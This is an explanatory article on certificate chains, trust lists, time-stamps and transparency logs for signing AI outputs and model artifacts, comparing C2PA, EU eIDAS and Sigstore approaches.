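# Root keys, issuers and signed records: chains of authority for signed AI outputs

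## How a chain of authority reaches from a root key to a signed AI output

A signed AI output is an image, text, recording or logged decision from an AI system, with a digital signature attached. Software elsewhere can use the signature to check which organisation signed the output and whether anyone has changed it since. The operator, the organisation that runs the AI system, makes the signature with a secret key. Other organisations' software accepts that key only because an authority has vouched for it in a certificate. Another authority has vouched for that one, and so on back to a key that the software has held from the start. Engineers call this sequence a certification path or a chain of trust. The keys, certificates and authorities together make up a public key infrastructure.

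X.509, the usual certificate format, dates from 1988. Web browsers use it to check websites, and PDF readers use it to check signed documents. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes a standard for signed records attached to media, chose the same format. In a white paper answering common questions about the standard, C2PA (2025) explains that it prefers established technology because existing systems can adopt it more easily.

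### Hashes, key pairs, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits. The same file always produces the same hash, changing a single pixel in an image produces a very different hash, and nobody should be able to find two files with the same hash. A hash can therefore be used in place of the file.

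A key pair consists of two numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key, *sk*, secret and shares the public key, *pk*. To sign data *m*, the owner computes the signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *H(m)*), where *H* is a hash function. Anyone else can check the signature by computing Verify(*pk*, *H(m)*, *s*), which returns yes or no. Only a holder of *sk* should be able to produce an *s* that passes. If someone changes *m* after signing, *H(m)* changes and the check returns no.

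The key *pk* is only a number and does not reveal whose it is. A certificate links a key to its holder in a small file that contains the public key, the holder's name and some limits on the key's use. A certificate authority signs the whole file. Certificates are not secret. According to *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the internet standard better known as RFC 5280, they can be sent over untrusted networks and kept in unsecured storage because any software can check their signatures and dates for itself. How far a certificate can be trusted depends on how carefully the authority checked the name before signing, and is limited by the strength of the algorithms and devices that made the signature.

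### The four layers

The chain starts at the root, or trust anchor, a public key that a verifier (the software that does the checking) accepts in advance, without proof from any other key. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure*, a 2005 guide from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes validation as tracing the link between a name and a key back to this trusted key. Whoever runs the verifier sets the policy on which root to trust, and the root must arrive by a separate trustworthy route, such as installation with the software. An attacker who can add another key to the verifier's store can make it accept false certificates without breaking any signatures.

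For the same reason, a public key included in a record cannot authenticate that record. A forger could make a key pair, sign a false record and enclose the matching public key. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a protocol for signed records of decisions by AI systems, includes an explicit rule against authenticating a record with a public key that the producer declares in it.

The issuer, one layer below the root, is an intermediate certificate authority that the root has authorised to certify other keys. It signs the signing certificate, which names the operator's key and does not allow that key to certify others. The bottom layer is a signed record rather than a certificate. The operator signs it when the output is made, and it contains a hash of the output and statements about the output's origin. C2PA's version is the manifest, which contains the statements, a claim that ties them together and a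 signature over the claim.

Putting an issuer between the root and the operators adds a link to the chain, but it helps protect the root's private key from theft. No higher key can revoke a root, so the only remedy for a stolen root key is to change the list of trusted keys in every verifier that holds it. The root's keepers therefore store its private key on a disconnected device and use it rarely, to certify or revoke an issuer. The issuer handles daily certification, which requires a networked machine that intruders can reach. If someone steals the issuer's key, the root's keepers can revoke that issuer and certify a replacement without changing the root that verifiers trust.

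Cooper advises authorities to hold their keys in tamper-resistant modules and to separate duties so that no one person controls the whole process. The standard also recommends a secure backup, because an authority that merely loses its key can no longer sign revocation lists or switch to a new key in the normal way.

Delegation of this kind is safe only within limits. Each certificate carries its limits inside the signed data, so nobody can loosen them without spoiling the signature. The main ones are these:

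- **Dates.** A certificate has a start and an end. Cooper defines the span between them as the period for which the authority undertakes to maintain information about the certificate's status. The end date marks the end of that undertaking, and the key may still be perfectly strong.
- **Power to certify.** A yes-or-no field records whether the holder may certify other keys. An authority can add a number, the path length constraint, that caps how many further issuers may stand below.
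- **Permitted uses.** One field lists basic operations, such as signing data, signing certificates or signing revocation lists. Another lists purposes, such as signing software or issuing time-stamps.
- **Names.** An authority can confine an issuer to certain names, for example those under a single web domain.

An authority can also mark a field as critical. A verifier that does not recognise a critical field must reject the certificate, which stops old software from ignoring limits it was not written to check.

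### An invented example

The chain in this table is invented, as is Acme Images, a company that runs an image model. All dates begin at midnight UTC.

| Layer | Holder | Dates | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Root R | 1 January 2026 to 1 January 2046 | Certifies issuers |
| Issuer | Issuer A | 1 January 2026 to 1 January 2031 | Certifies signing keys but no further issuers; signs revocation lists |
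| Signing certificate | Acme Images | 1 February 2027 to 2 May 2027 (90 days) | Signs records; certifies nothing |
| Signed record | Acme Images | Signed on 1 March 2027 | None |

On 1 March 2027 a customer asks Acme's model for a picture of a harbour. Acme's software creates a record containing a hash of the finished image, a statement that an AI model generated it, and the model's identity. The software signs the record with Acme's private key and sends a hash of the signature to a time-stamp authority, Authority T, which returns a signed token with the date and time. The software then embeds the record, signature and token in the image file.

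A newspaper receives the file on 10 March. The file contains the image, the record and its signature, the token from Authority T, Acme's signing certificate and Issuer A's certificate. It does not contain Root R's certificate because the newspaper's verifier already holds it, and under C2PA's technical specification a signer includes every certificate except the root's.

### Path validation, step by step

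The procedure in section 6 of Cooper's standard checks whether a name belongs with a public key, given that the verifier trusts the root. In a path of *n* certificates, the root must have issued certificate 1, the subject of each certificate must be the issuer of the next, certificate *n* must be the one being checked, and every certificate must have been valid at the relevant time. The root supplies a name and a key as inputs but isn't part of the path, so in the example *n* is 2, with Issuer A's certificate first and Acme's second.

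The verifier starts with Root R's key for checking the next signature, "Root R" as the next expected issuer name, and a counter, set to 2, that limits the length of the path.

The verifier then makes four basic checks on Issuer A's certificate. The signature must verify under Root R's key. The current date, 10 March 2027, must fall between 1 January 2026 and 1 January 2031. The certificate must not have been revoked, and it must name Root R as its issuer. The verifier also compares the names in the certificate with any limits on names that apply at this point in the chain.

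Because another certificate follows, the verifier must check that Issuer A was allowed to issue certificates. Issuer A's certificate must mark it as an authority and include signing certificates among the permitted uses, and the counter must be above zero. The verifier lowers the counter to 1, then to 0 because Issuer A may not create further issuers. If the certificate limits names, the verifier combines those limits with the earlier ones. It keeps only the permitted names common to both sets and adds the new exclusions to the old ones, so no later certificate can restore a name that an earlier one ruled out. The verifier then replaces Root R's key and name with Issuer A's as the working values.

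The verifier then runs the same four basic checks on Acme's certificate, against Issuer A's key and name. Because this certificate is the last in the path, it doesn't need the authority to issue others. The verifier processes any remaining critical fields, then returns success and Acme's public key. If any check had failed, the procedure would have ended there.

Suppose Acme, or a thief with Acme's key, signs a certificate for one more key and adds it to the path. Acme's certificate is now in the middle of the path, so it has to pass the tests for an authority. It fails three of them because it does not mark Acme as an authority, its permitted uses do not include signing certificates, and the counter is already at 0.

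The procedure also tracks certificate policies, which are codes that identify the rules under which an authority issued a certificate. The original method for tracking them could use exponentially growing resources in the worst case, which an attacker could exploit to stall a verifier. Benjamin (2024) replaced it with an equivalent but more efficient method.

The verifier doesn't check root R's end date in these steps. According to the IETF's *Using Trust Anchor Constraints during Certification Path Processing* (2010), the procedure requires only the root's name and key, and a verifier may choose whether to enforce other limits on a root. The 2046 end date therefore applies only in verifiers whose makers chose to enforce it, though every verifier that follows the standard must check the dates on the issuer and signing certificates.

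After validating the chain, the verifier has a key it can attribute to Acme, but it must still check the image. It confirms that Acme's certificate permits this kind of signing, which the basic procedure leaves to each application. It then checks the record's signature with Acme's key, hashes the image and compares the result with the hash in the record. The hashes differ if someone has retouched the harbour, and the signature fails if someone has edited the statement about the model. If someone has removed the record from the file, the verifier has nothing to check and cannot tell from the absence alone whether a record ever existed.

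### Expiry, revocation and trusted time-stamps

A certificate expires when its end date passes, without any announcement. Expiry limits how long a stolen key is useful, provided that verifiers insist on a current certificate, and it means the authority doesn't have to track old certificates forever. But certificates expire even when nothing is wrong. For example, the procedure above rejects Acme's certificate when run with the date 3 May 2027, although nobody has tampered with the image or the key.

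An issuer revokes a certificate by announcing, before its end date, that verifiers must no longer trust it. The reason may be theft or just a change of name. In the older method, the authority regularly publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates, and verifiers check the latest list. If the authority publishes once a week, verifiers may not learn of a theft for up to a week. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a verifier ask about one certificate and get an answer at once. Cooper notes that a signed list can come from any server, trusted or not, whereas a verifier that asks an online service has to trust the service. A verifier that skips the check gets less assurance from the same chain.

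A trusted time-stamp is a signed statement that data existed by a given time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out how an authority issues one. The authority receives only a hash of the data, may check only that the hash is the right length for its hash function, and signs the hash and the time with a key it uses only for time-stamping. The time-stamp does not show how long the data had already existed, so Authority T would stamp the hash of a ten-year-old photograph as readily as that of a new one.

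Acme got a time-stamp token for its signature, so a verifier that opens the file in 2028 can check the token and then test Acme's certificate against the token's date, 1 March 2027, instead of the present day. According to Adams and colleagues, the token must apply to this signature, its date must fall within the certificate's validity period, and any revocation must have come after that date. The method works only if the signer gets the token soon after signing, and they suggest doing so within minutes or hours.

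### What a thief gains from each key

The damage from a stolen key depends on its place in the chain. According to Cooper, someone who steals a user's key can impersonate that user, but the theft of an authority's key could be catastrophic, because a thief who goes unnoticed can issue both false certificates and false revocation lists. Time-stamp keys are outside the chain from root to record, but a stolen one can make the chain's dates unreliable. The table applies this to the example.

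| Stolen key | What the thief can do | What the thief cannot do with this key alone | What ends the misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root R | Certify new issuers, and through them sign as any operator | Deceive verifiers that do not hold Root R | Every verifier removes Root R |
| Issuer A | Certify keys in Acme's name or any other; publish false revocation lists | Create further issuers | Root R revokes Issuer A and verifiers learn of it, or Issuer A's certificate expires on 1 January 2031 |
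| Acme's signing key | Sign false records as Acme | Certify another key, or sign as another operator | Issuer A revokes the certificate and verifiers learn of it, or it expires on 2 May 2027 |
| Authority T's time-stamp key | Issue tokens with any date, past or future | Sign a record as Acme | The authority above T revokes T's certificate, and verifiers stop trusting every token from that key |

The entries for expiry apply to a verifier that checks certificates against the present date. A verifier that accepts time-stamps is open to an attack that uses two stolen keys. In 2028, Acme's old signing key is almost useless to a thief on its own, because any correctly dated token would carry a date after 2 May 2027. A thief who also has Authority T's key can sign a new image, date the token 1 March 2027 and pass every check.

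Each remedy also harms honest users. If Root R revokes Issuer A, the certificates of every operator under that issuer become invalid too. If Authority T loses control of its key, genuine tokens become as doubtful as forged ones. Adams and colleagues suggest two partial defences. One is an audit trail of all tokens issued, which may help to separate genuine tokens from false ones, and the other is a second token from a different authority.

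### Authorship and truth

A valid signature shows who signed which bytes, provided that the issuer checked the signer's name properly and nobody else had the key. It does not show that the content is true.

Acme could sign a record falsely stating that a camera took the harbour picture, and every step above would still succeed. Abak notes that a producer with a valid key can sign a well-formed false report and can leave out events it would rather not mention. C2PA likewise disclaims any judgement about whether the information in a manifest is true. A verifier can establish only that the record is intact, belongs to this file and comes from a signer whose chain ends at an accepted root.

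AI agents take actions as well as produce content, so there are several stages at which a signed record can differ from what happened. Abak separates the decision, the delivery of the instruction, its execution and its effect, and requires separate evidence for each. For example, a signed decision to block a bank transfer does not prove that the bank's software received the instruction, that the software executed it, or that the money stayed in the account.

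### Four views of how to anchor the chain

People disagree about who should be at the top of the chain. Some want a body such as C2PA to vet certificate authorities and publish a trust list of those that all verifiers should accept. Others want issuers to certify each key for only minutes and enter every certificate in a public log, so that a stolen key soon becomes useless and outsiders can spot a certificate that should not exist. A third group wants the signing key locked in attested hardware, a device that can also sign a statement about itself and the software it runs. A fourth wants each operator to publish its own keys, for instance on its own web domain, with no need for an outside authority to vouch for them.

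Four questions divide these views:

- Can a verifier trust a signed output after its certificate expires?
- Can anyone withdraw a compromised issuer in time?
- Who must approve a new link when one AI agent delegates work to another?
- How can roots and issuers give way to new ones without the loss of old records?

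## The case for a published list of certificate authorities

The newspaper in the example could trace Acme's picture to Root R only because someone had already put Root R in its verifier. If each verifier maker chose its own roots, 50 makers considering 200 companies with signing products would face up to 10,000 separate decisions about whom to accept. With a shared list, each company applies once and each maker adopts the list once, for a total of 250 steps. A shared list also makes its publisher responsible for dealing with bad authorities. If a root's keepers prove careless or dishonest, the publisher can remove the root from the list, and verifiers drop it when they next update.

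C2PA and the authorities that issue under its list support a published list. In its white paper, C2PA cites as precedents the lists that browsers, Adobe and the European Union use. The browser precedent fits only loosely. C2PA wants every verifier of its records to use the same list, but Mozilla, Apple, Google and Microsoft each decide which authorities their own software accepts for websites, so one can reject an authority that another keeps.

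### What the two lists contain

C2PA keeps one list of authorities that certify signing products and another of authorities that certify time-stamp services. According to *Trust lists*, a guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes open-source software for the standard, an entry can be a root or an issuer below one. If C2PA lists Issuer A but not Root R above it, the verifier starts the chain at Issuer A, and the listing does not cover Root R's other issuers.

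In version 2.3 of its technical specification, C2PA (2026) recommends that each entry carry a start date and, once C2PA stops trusting the authority, an end date. A verifier compares those dates with the record's time-stamp or, if it has none, with the present date. Suppose C2PA ends its trust in Root R on 1 June 2027. The newspaper's verifier still accepts the harbour picture, which is time-stamped 1 March, but rejects one that Acme time-stamps in July. After 1 June it also rejects any Acme picture without a time-stamp, however old. C2PA can therefore drop an authority while most earlier records from that authority's customers remain usable.

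Each entry also applies to a particular purpose, which is marked in the certificate. Since version 2.2 (May 2025), C2PA has limited its list to certificates marked for signing C2PA records. Before that, the standard relied on the general marks for email protection and document signing. Authorities sell certificates with those marks to many kinds of customers, so the marks didn't show that a product had been approved.

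Older software may still check for the old marks. One revision of the tests for BoringSSL, Google's cryptography library, checks that a certificate for signing C2PA records produces an error if it has neither old mark. C2PA advises signers who want compatibility with older verifiers to include an old mark alongside the new one.

In a smaller change, version 2.3 lets a program that builds a picture from older pictures note which trust list it used to check their records, and which version of that list. This will help anyone who later asks why the program accepted an authority that C2PA has since removed.

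### How a product gets its certificate

A C2PA certificate applies to a product. In version 2.0 (January 2024), C2PA stopped treating people and organisations as the actors behind a record, and introduced its list of certificate authorities to cover certificates for hardware and software. If Acme wants verifiers everywhere to recognise its image generator, it needs C2PA to approve the generator and a listed authority to certify the generator's key.

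C2PA handles the approval through its conformance programme. Under the process described in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, Acme would have to sign a legal agreement and submit diagrams and documents showing how the product generates and stores its keys and how it resists misuse. Programme staff may ask questions, and if they accept the product, C2PA adds it to a public list of conforming products.

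SSL.com, an authority on the trust list, describes the next steps in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*. Acme sends SSL.com the letter of conformance from C2PA and a request containing the product's public key. SSL.com checks that Acme is a registered and operating business, checks the product, and then signs the certificate. Listed authorities may issue production certificates only to products that have passed.

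Products receive one of two Assurance Levels, which express how confident C2PA is that the records a product signs reflect its intended behaviour. Level 1 is more flexible. Level 2 requires the product to keep its key in hardware and to supply what C2PA calls dynamic evidence, such as a statement signed by the device when it requests a certificate. The authority writes the level into the certificate. C2PA sets a ceiling for each product from its overall design, but a particular copy may get a lower level. For example, an app with a Level 2 ceiling might receive a Level 1 certificate on an old phone that cannot supply the hardware evidence.

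C2PA sets rules for the authorities in a public certificate policy. An authority usually explains in a second document, called a practice statement, how it complies. TrustAsia's *亚洲诚信C2PA证书电子认证业务规则* (2026), a practice statement from a company in Shanghai, has sections on physical security, duties that must be divided among different people, audit logs, replacement of the authority's keys, leaked private keys and the closure of the business.

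Certificates under the list can last longer than the 90 days in the Acme example. SSL.com's free offer includes one Level 1 certificate valid for a year, which could give a thief about four times as long to use a stolen key.

The value of the approval depends on how C2PA checks what applicants tell it. C2PA's *FAQs* describe the requirements as stringent and the products as vetted. But according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), the notes from a talk by Scott Perry in May 2025, applicants in the first phase would assert for themselves that they met the requirements, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. Staff who read an applicant's diagrams can spot a bad design, but they are less likely to notice that a product differs from its diagrams.

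SSL.com reports in *SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates* (2026) that it is accredited under WebTrust, an audit scheme for certificate authorities. So outsiders seem to examine the authorities more closely than the products, although the product determines what goes into a record.

Someone who steals an approved product's key can fake a record without breaking any cryptography, so C2PA also overstates its case when it writes that faking one would require breaking current cryptographic standards.

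### Limits on what each key may sign

Under C2PA, only the key for the last certificate in a chain may sign records, time-stamps or OCSP responses. This rule keeps issuers' keys off the servers that produce images, which are more exposed to intruders. It gives little protection if someone steals an issuer's key, because the thief can certify a new key and sign records with that.

No certificate may serve more than one of those three jobs, so someone who steals Acme's signing key can't use it to backdate a picture or to falsely tell a verifier that Acme's revoked certificate is still good. Verifiers also keep the trust anchors for time-stamp services in a separate store, so being on the signers' list doesn't let Root R certify a time-stamp service.

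The separation applies to keys and certificates, so one company can still run several of the services. SSL.com's free offer combines the signing certificate with 10,000 time-stamps a year. Intruders who took over both services at such a company could certify a key in Acme's name and put any date they liked on records signed with it. Buying time-stamps elsewhere would not protect Acme, because verifiers accept time-stamps from any listed service.

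C2PA requires verifiers to reject certificates that break its technical profile, such as those with RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits. Most of these rules do not apply to certificates that a user personally trusts. A verifier may let users keep such certificates in a private credential store, which C2PA compares to an address book. For example, a picture editor who has met a photographer and received her certificate in person could add it there. The entry covers only that certificate and cannot be used to validate others. The store must start empty, and only the user can add or remove entries.

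### Well-Formed, Valid and Trusted

A verifier reports its findings on a manifest in three ascending states. A Well-Formed manifest follows the standard's rules on structure and content. A Valid manifest is also unaltered since signing, and its signature passes with a certificate that was in date and that the issuer had not revoked. A Trusted manifest is Valid and has a signer whom the verifier accepts, through a trust list or the private store. The definitions lead to these results:

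| Case | Highest state of the manifest |
|---|---|
| Acme's certificate leads to a listed authority and every check succeeds | Trusted |
| A photographer made her own certificate, and the newspaper has put it in its private store | Trusted |
| A forger made a root and a certificate in Acme's name, and the verifier knows neither | Valid |
| The issuer had revoked Acme's certificate before Acme signed | Well-Formed |
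| Someone retouched the image and left Acme's record alone | Trusted, but the image itself is not Valid |

The list matters to readers because C2PA allows a verifier to attribute a Valid manifest to the program named inside it, and a forger can type any program's name there. If a website shows the same tick for Valid and Trusted manifests, readers can't use the tick to tell the forger's manifest from Acme's.

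The states also don't show the assurance level. Level 1 and Level 2 products both receive the state Trusted, so a newspaper that wants to accept only Level 2 products needs software that reads the level from the certificate.

### Who pays and who is left out

Anyone may implement the standard without paying a licence fee or joining C2PA, but C2PA lets each authority set the price of its certificates, which may rise with the assurance level. SSL.com's free offer would suit a small developer, but an AI service that made a million pictures a day would use up the offer's 10,000 time-stamps in under 15 minutes. Preparing the security documents also takes time, and SSL.com sells templates and access to specialists to help with this.

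Supporters can reply that authorities compete on price. DigiCert, for example, also has roots on the lists and sells Level 1 certificates to camera makers. But buyers probably had little choice at first. SSL.com announced on 18 February 2026 that it was the first publicly trusted authority to issue production certificates, seven weeks after conforming products had to start using listed authorities.

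The evaluation troubles some developers more than the fee would. Until the end of 2025, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*, a developer could buy an ordinary email certificate from any authority and ask to join C2PA's previous, interim list. Now a developer who changes a few lines of an open-source signing tool needs a legal agreement and a security review to get the modified tool listed. A volunteer project, or an activist with good reasons to avoid signing legal papers, may lack the money and the desire to do this.

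Under the C2PA specification, a verifier should offer a private store and let users add other authorities, and its maker should supply some by default or offer lists from other bodies. For example, the IPTC, a standards body for the news media, keeps a list of verified news publishers. It began in 2024 with Truepic as the certificate authority and the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada as trial participants. The German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle joined later, and GlobalSign became a second authority. The certificates confirm a publisher's identity but do not assess its editorial position. The IPTC warns that a certificate may stay on its list after the issuer has revoked it, so verifiers must still check for revocation.

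Christian Paquin has tried a lighter design, in which the list contains only the web addresses where signers publish their own keys. His sample list had two signers. In both designs, someone other than C2PA decides who belongs on the list.

These alternatives work well among parties who already know each other, but they do less for a signer who wants recognition from the general public, because most people never change the defaults in their software. For example, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Supports C2PA Metadata For About This Image Feature*, Google may tell users how an image was made or edited if the record follows version 2.1 or later and the signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's list. A careful publisher with a self-made certificate can produce a Valid record, but that record does not meet Google's conditions.

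SSL.com also sells identity certificates for people and organisations, called CAWG certificates. An organisation can use one to sign a statement inside a manifest, but it still needs a C2PA certificate to sign the manifest itself.

### The power of the list's owner

C2PA writes the standard, sets the policy for certificate authorities, runs the evaluation and publishes the lists. It describes the programme as a "risk-based, transparent and unbiased governance process" and promises a place to any organisation that runs a certificate authority and meets the policy. Public criteria make it harder for C2PA to refuse a qualified applicant without explanation. They offer less protection against unfair criteria, because C2PA can rewrite them.

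Companies with a commercial interest in signed media help run that body. C2PA announced in July 2026 that TikTok had joined its steering committee. Companies that sign or display media therefore help govern the rules their competitors must meet, though this does not show that anyone has misused the list.

C2PA requires all verifiers to recognise the authorities on its list. It lets the makers of verifiers add others, but gives them no permission to leave one out. A maker that thought a listed authority careless would have to persuade C2PA to remove it or else break the standard, whereas a browser company with the same doubts can act alone. C2PA's supporters would answer that a list loses its point if each maker edits it, because signers could no longer tell which verifiers would accept their records. That is a fair answer, but if makers can't remove authorities themselves, C2PA's speed and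 judgement in removing them matter much more.

C2PA already uses the list to influence how fast companies upgrade. It stopped adding certificates to the interim list on 1 January 2026, and says that ending support for those certificates over time should encourage upgrades "without strict mandates". The aim is reasonable, since C2PA fixed known security flaws in version 2.1. But a company content with its older software will eventually have to change it to stay recognised.

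Admitting more authorities would reduce each one's power over prices, but it would also add risk. Verifiers check the chain against the list of authorities and do not consult the list of conforming products. A thief with an authority's key can therefore certify a false product that every verifier will trust, unless the authority's certificate limits the names it may certify. If each of *k* authorities has an independent chance *p* of losing control of its key in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With illustrative figures of 20 authorities and a 1% chance each, the result is about 18%.

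The same gap affects removals. If C2PA removes a dishonest product from the list of conforming products, the product's signatures still pass validation until its certificate expires or the certificate authority revokes it.

The public can search the current lists of authorities and products in C2PA's Conformance Explorer. In February 2026, C2PA reported that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials, its name for these records. This more widely quoted number shows broad interest in the standard, but not how many products have passed the evaluation, because anyone can build on the standard without applying for evaluation.

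### Lists under state supervision

In the European Union, public authorities supervise the providers on the lists. The eIDAS regulation of 2014, which the EU revised in 2024, covers electronic signatures, time-stamps and seals (an organisation's equivalent of a signature). A provider must undergo audits to be "qualified". Its qualified signatures and seals have legal effect in every member state, which no private list can offer.

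*Cryptographic Provenance for AI Outputs* (Sokolov, 2026) argues that operators should use this system for AI outputs. It points to Estonia, where nearly every adult holds a qualified certificate through an identity card or a mobile phone. Estonian signing software finds the country's approved providers through an EU-wide list of national lists. Private companies in Estonia routinely use trusted time-stamps in their contracts. Because people already rely on this infrastructure, an AI operator would not have to wait for a new body to win acceptance.

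In Sokolov's design, software signs each AI output much as Acme's does, with the time-stamp optional. It also saves the certificate's revocation status at the time of signing, so that a later verifier can see it. He proposes the method mainly for the logs and technical information that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, and reports working deployments in environmental monitoring, building audits and education. These show that the software runs, but not that a regulator would accept the records as sufficient, which Sokolov does not claim. His paper is a draft, and he builds the system it describes.

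An EU seal identifies the organisation that signed the harbour picture, and that identification has legal force, but it does not show whether anyone has reviewed the image generator's security. A C2PA certificate indicates that the product passed such a review, but it has no special legal effect. A verifier's maker could support both kinds of list, because C2PA allows other lists for other purposes, including document signing. The maker could add the EU's lists among these for certificates that also meet C2PA's technical profile.

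State supervision also has drawbacks. Sokolov describes a draft EU rule under which a qualified provider could never reuse a serial number across all its certificate authorities. Serial numbers currently need to be unique only within each authority, so a provider with several authorities would have to coordinate them. He puts the chance of complying at 90–95% for a central service that assigns every number, and at 35–60% for a provider that picks numbers at random and checks for duplicates afterwards. The percentages are his own estimates, but the rule would create real work for providers, including any AI operator that ran its own qualified authority.

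Sokolov assumes that qualified providers keep their keys safe and does not consider an attacker who has stolen one. State audits may make such a theft less likely. If a key were stolen, the EU would need to remove the provider from its national list and get that change to verifiers as urgently as C2PA would.

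## The case for certificates that last minutes and a public log

An operator under C2PA's list or the EU's may have to guard a signing key for months, and if someone steals it, everyone depends on revocation. With Sigstore, an open-source signing project, the operator makes a new key for each signature and deletes it afterwards, so nobody has to look after it. A public log records what the key signed. Sigstore calls this keyless signing, although each signature still uses a key.

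Developers built Sigstore for software packages, and some now use it for AI models. For AI outputs and records of what agents do, there are mostly proposals and prototypes.

### From login to log

Suppose Acme signs its harbour picture this way. Sigstore's *Security model* and the project's other guides describe these steps:

1. Acme's server logs in to an identity provider such as GitHub or Google. The provider returns a login token, a signed statement of which account has logged in.
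2. The server creates a key pair in memory. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, and signs the account's identifier to prove that it holds the private key.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the account. It also enters the certificate in a public log. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, the certificate is valid for ten minutes.
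4. The server signs the record and gets a time-stamp. Rekor, Sigstore's log of signatures, used to supply the time itself, but Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains that the redesigned log leaves this to a separate time-stamp authority.
5. The server uploads the signature and certificate to Rekor, which returns a proof that the log includes them.
6. The server deletes the private key and attaches the certificate, time-stamp and proof to the picture.

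When the newspaper opens the file on 10 March, the certificate has been expired for nine days. The newspaper's verifier checks that the chain leads to Fulcio's root, that the time-stamp falls within the ten minutes when the certificate was valid, and that the log includes the signature.

The newspaper also has to know which account belongs to Acme. Fulcio certifies anyone who can log in, so a forger with an email address that resembles Acme's can get a valid certificate. Unlike C2PA's authorities, Fulcio does not check the company or the product.

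Short-lived certificates and a public log move some work from signers to verifiers. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 3,900 user-reported GitHub issues about Sigstore and four similar projects. Many concerned command-line tools, policy settings and verification. Signers seem to like the arrangement. People interviewed for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) were glad they no longer had to create and distribute keys, although six reported constraints with the log.

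### How long a stolen key stays useful

A thief can use a stolen signing key until its certificate expires or verifiers learn of its revocation, whichever comes first. If *R* is the certificate's remaining life at the time of the theft, *D* the time the operator takes to detect the theft, and *S* the time a revocation takes to reach verifiers, the exposure window is

*E* = min(*R*, *D* + *S*).

Without revocation, *E* equals *R*. If the theft is equally likely at any moment in a certificate's life *L*, *R* averages *L*/2. That gives 45 days for a 90-day certificate and 5 minutes for a 10-minute one.

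Revocation narrows the gap only a little unless it is very fast. If *D* + *S* always equals a time *T* shorter than *L*, the average window is *T* − *T*²/(2*L*). With a 90-day certificate and a week to detect the theft and spread the news, the average window is about 6.7 days, still more than 1,900 times as long as 5 minutes. To match the ten-minute certificate, the operator and issuer would have to notify every verifier within about five minutes of the theft. Sigstore therefore designed Fulcio to work without revocation.

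The calculation assumes that time-stamps are accurate and that verifiers reject signatures made after the certificate expires. Verifiers did not always reject them before Sigstore fixed a flaw that Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* disclosed in December 2026.

### Inclusion proofs and monitors

Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. Rekor signs this last hash, the root hash (which has nothing to do with a root key). In a log of eight entries with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₈, the root hash is

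*H*(*H*(*h*₁₂, *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄)), *h*₅₆₇₈),

where *h*₁₂ combines the first two entries and *h*₅₆₇₈ the last four. To show that the log includes entry 3, Rekor supplies *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. The verifier hashes entry 3, combines it with those three values and compares the result with the signed root hash. These three hashes are the inclusion proof.

*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a public log for language models that use outside tools, and notes that the size of a proof grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. For a log of a billion entries, a proof needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes with SHA-256.

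A dishonest log operator could keep two versions of the log and show one to Acme and the other to the newspaper. Independent witnesses make this harder by checking that each new version of the log only adds to the last one, and then signing its root hash. When Sigstore released Rekor v2, it had promised witnessing but not yet added it.

The log is of little use unless somebody reads it. Sigstore's monitoring program checks that nobody has rewritten old entries and searches for new entries under a given identity. Its documentation, pkg.go.dev's *rekor-monitor* (2024), recommends running it every hour. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work to prepare it for production, so that package maintainers hear quickly of signatures they did not make. Acme could use similar monitoring to learn that someone had obtained a certificate in its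 name. If its certificate authority kept no public log, Acme might find out only when a forged picture turned up.

Acme would still have to recognise the false entry. A company that signs one software release a month will notice an extra entry in the log, but a company that signs a million pictures a day needs software to compare every entry with its own records.

A search of the log may also miss entries. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) points out that a log could return ten matching entries when twenty exist, and each of the ten would pass its inclusion proof. He suggests downloading the whole log, sending each record to several logs, or having the log sign a statement that its answer is complete.

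### Use for AI models and agents

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, argues that AI models especially need signatures because users can't easily inspect a model for tampering. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends one signature over a list of hashes of all the model's files, and says the same approach could extend to datasets and agents.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment with keyless signing involving Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. When someone uploaded a model, the site obtained a short-lived certificate in the uploader's name, signed the model and logged the signature, all in the background.

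Some large companies use the same signature format without the keyless method. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, but users check them against NVIDIA's own certificate, according to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM used Sigstore for its Granite models up to version 4.2. For version 5.0 onwards, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* instructs users to check a certificate chain that ends at a DigiCert root. A company that has the resources to guard a key may gain less from keyless signing than a volunteer.

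Most of the work on agents concerns signing descriptions of them. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) applies keyless signing to agent cards, the files that describe an agent's identity and abilities to other agents. The signature shows which repository and automated build produced the card, but doesn't cover anything the agent later does. Red Hat labels the signing library a prototype and warns against using it in production. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) recommends Sigstore signatures for entries in a directory of agents.

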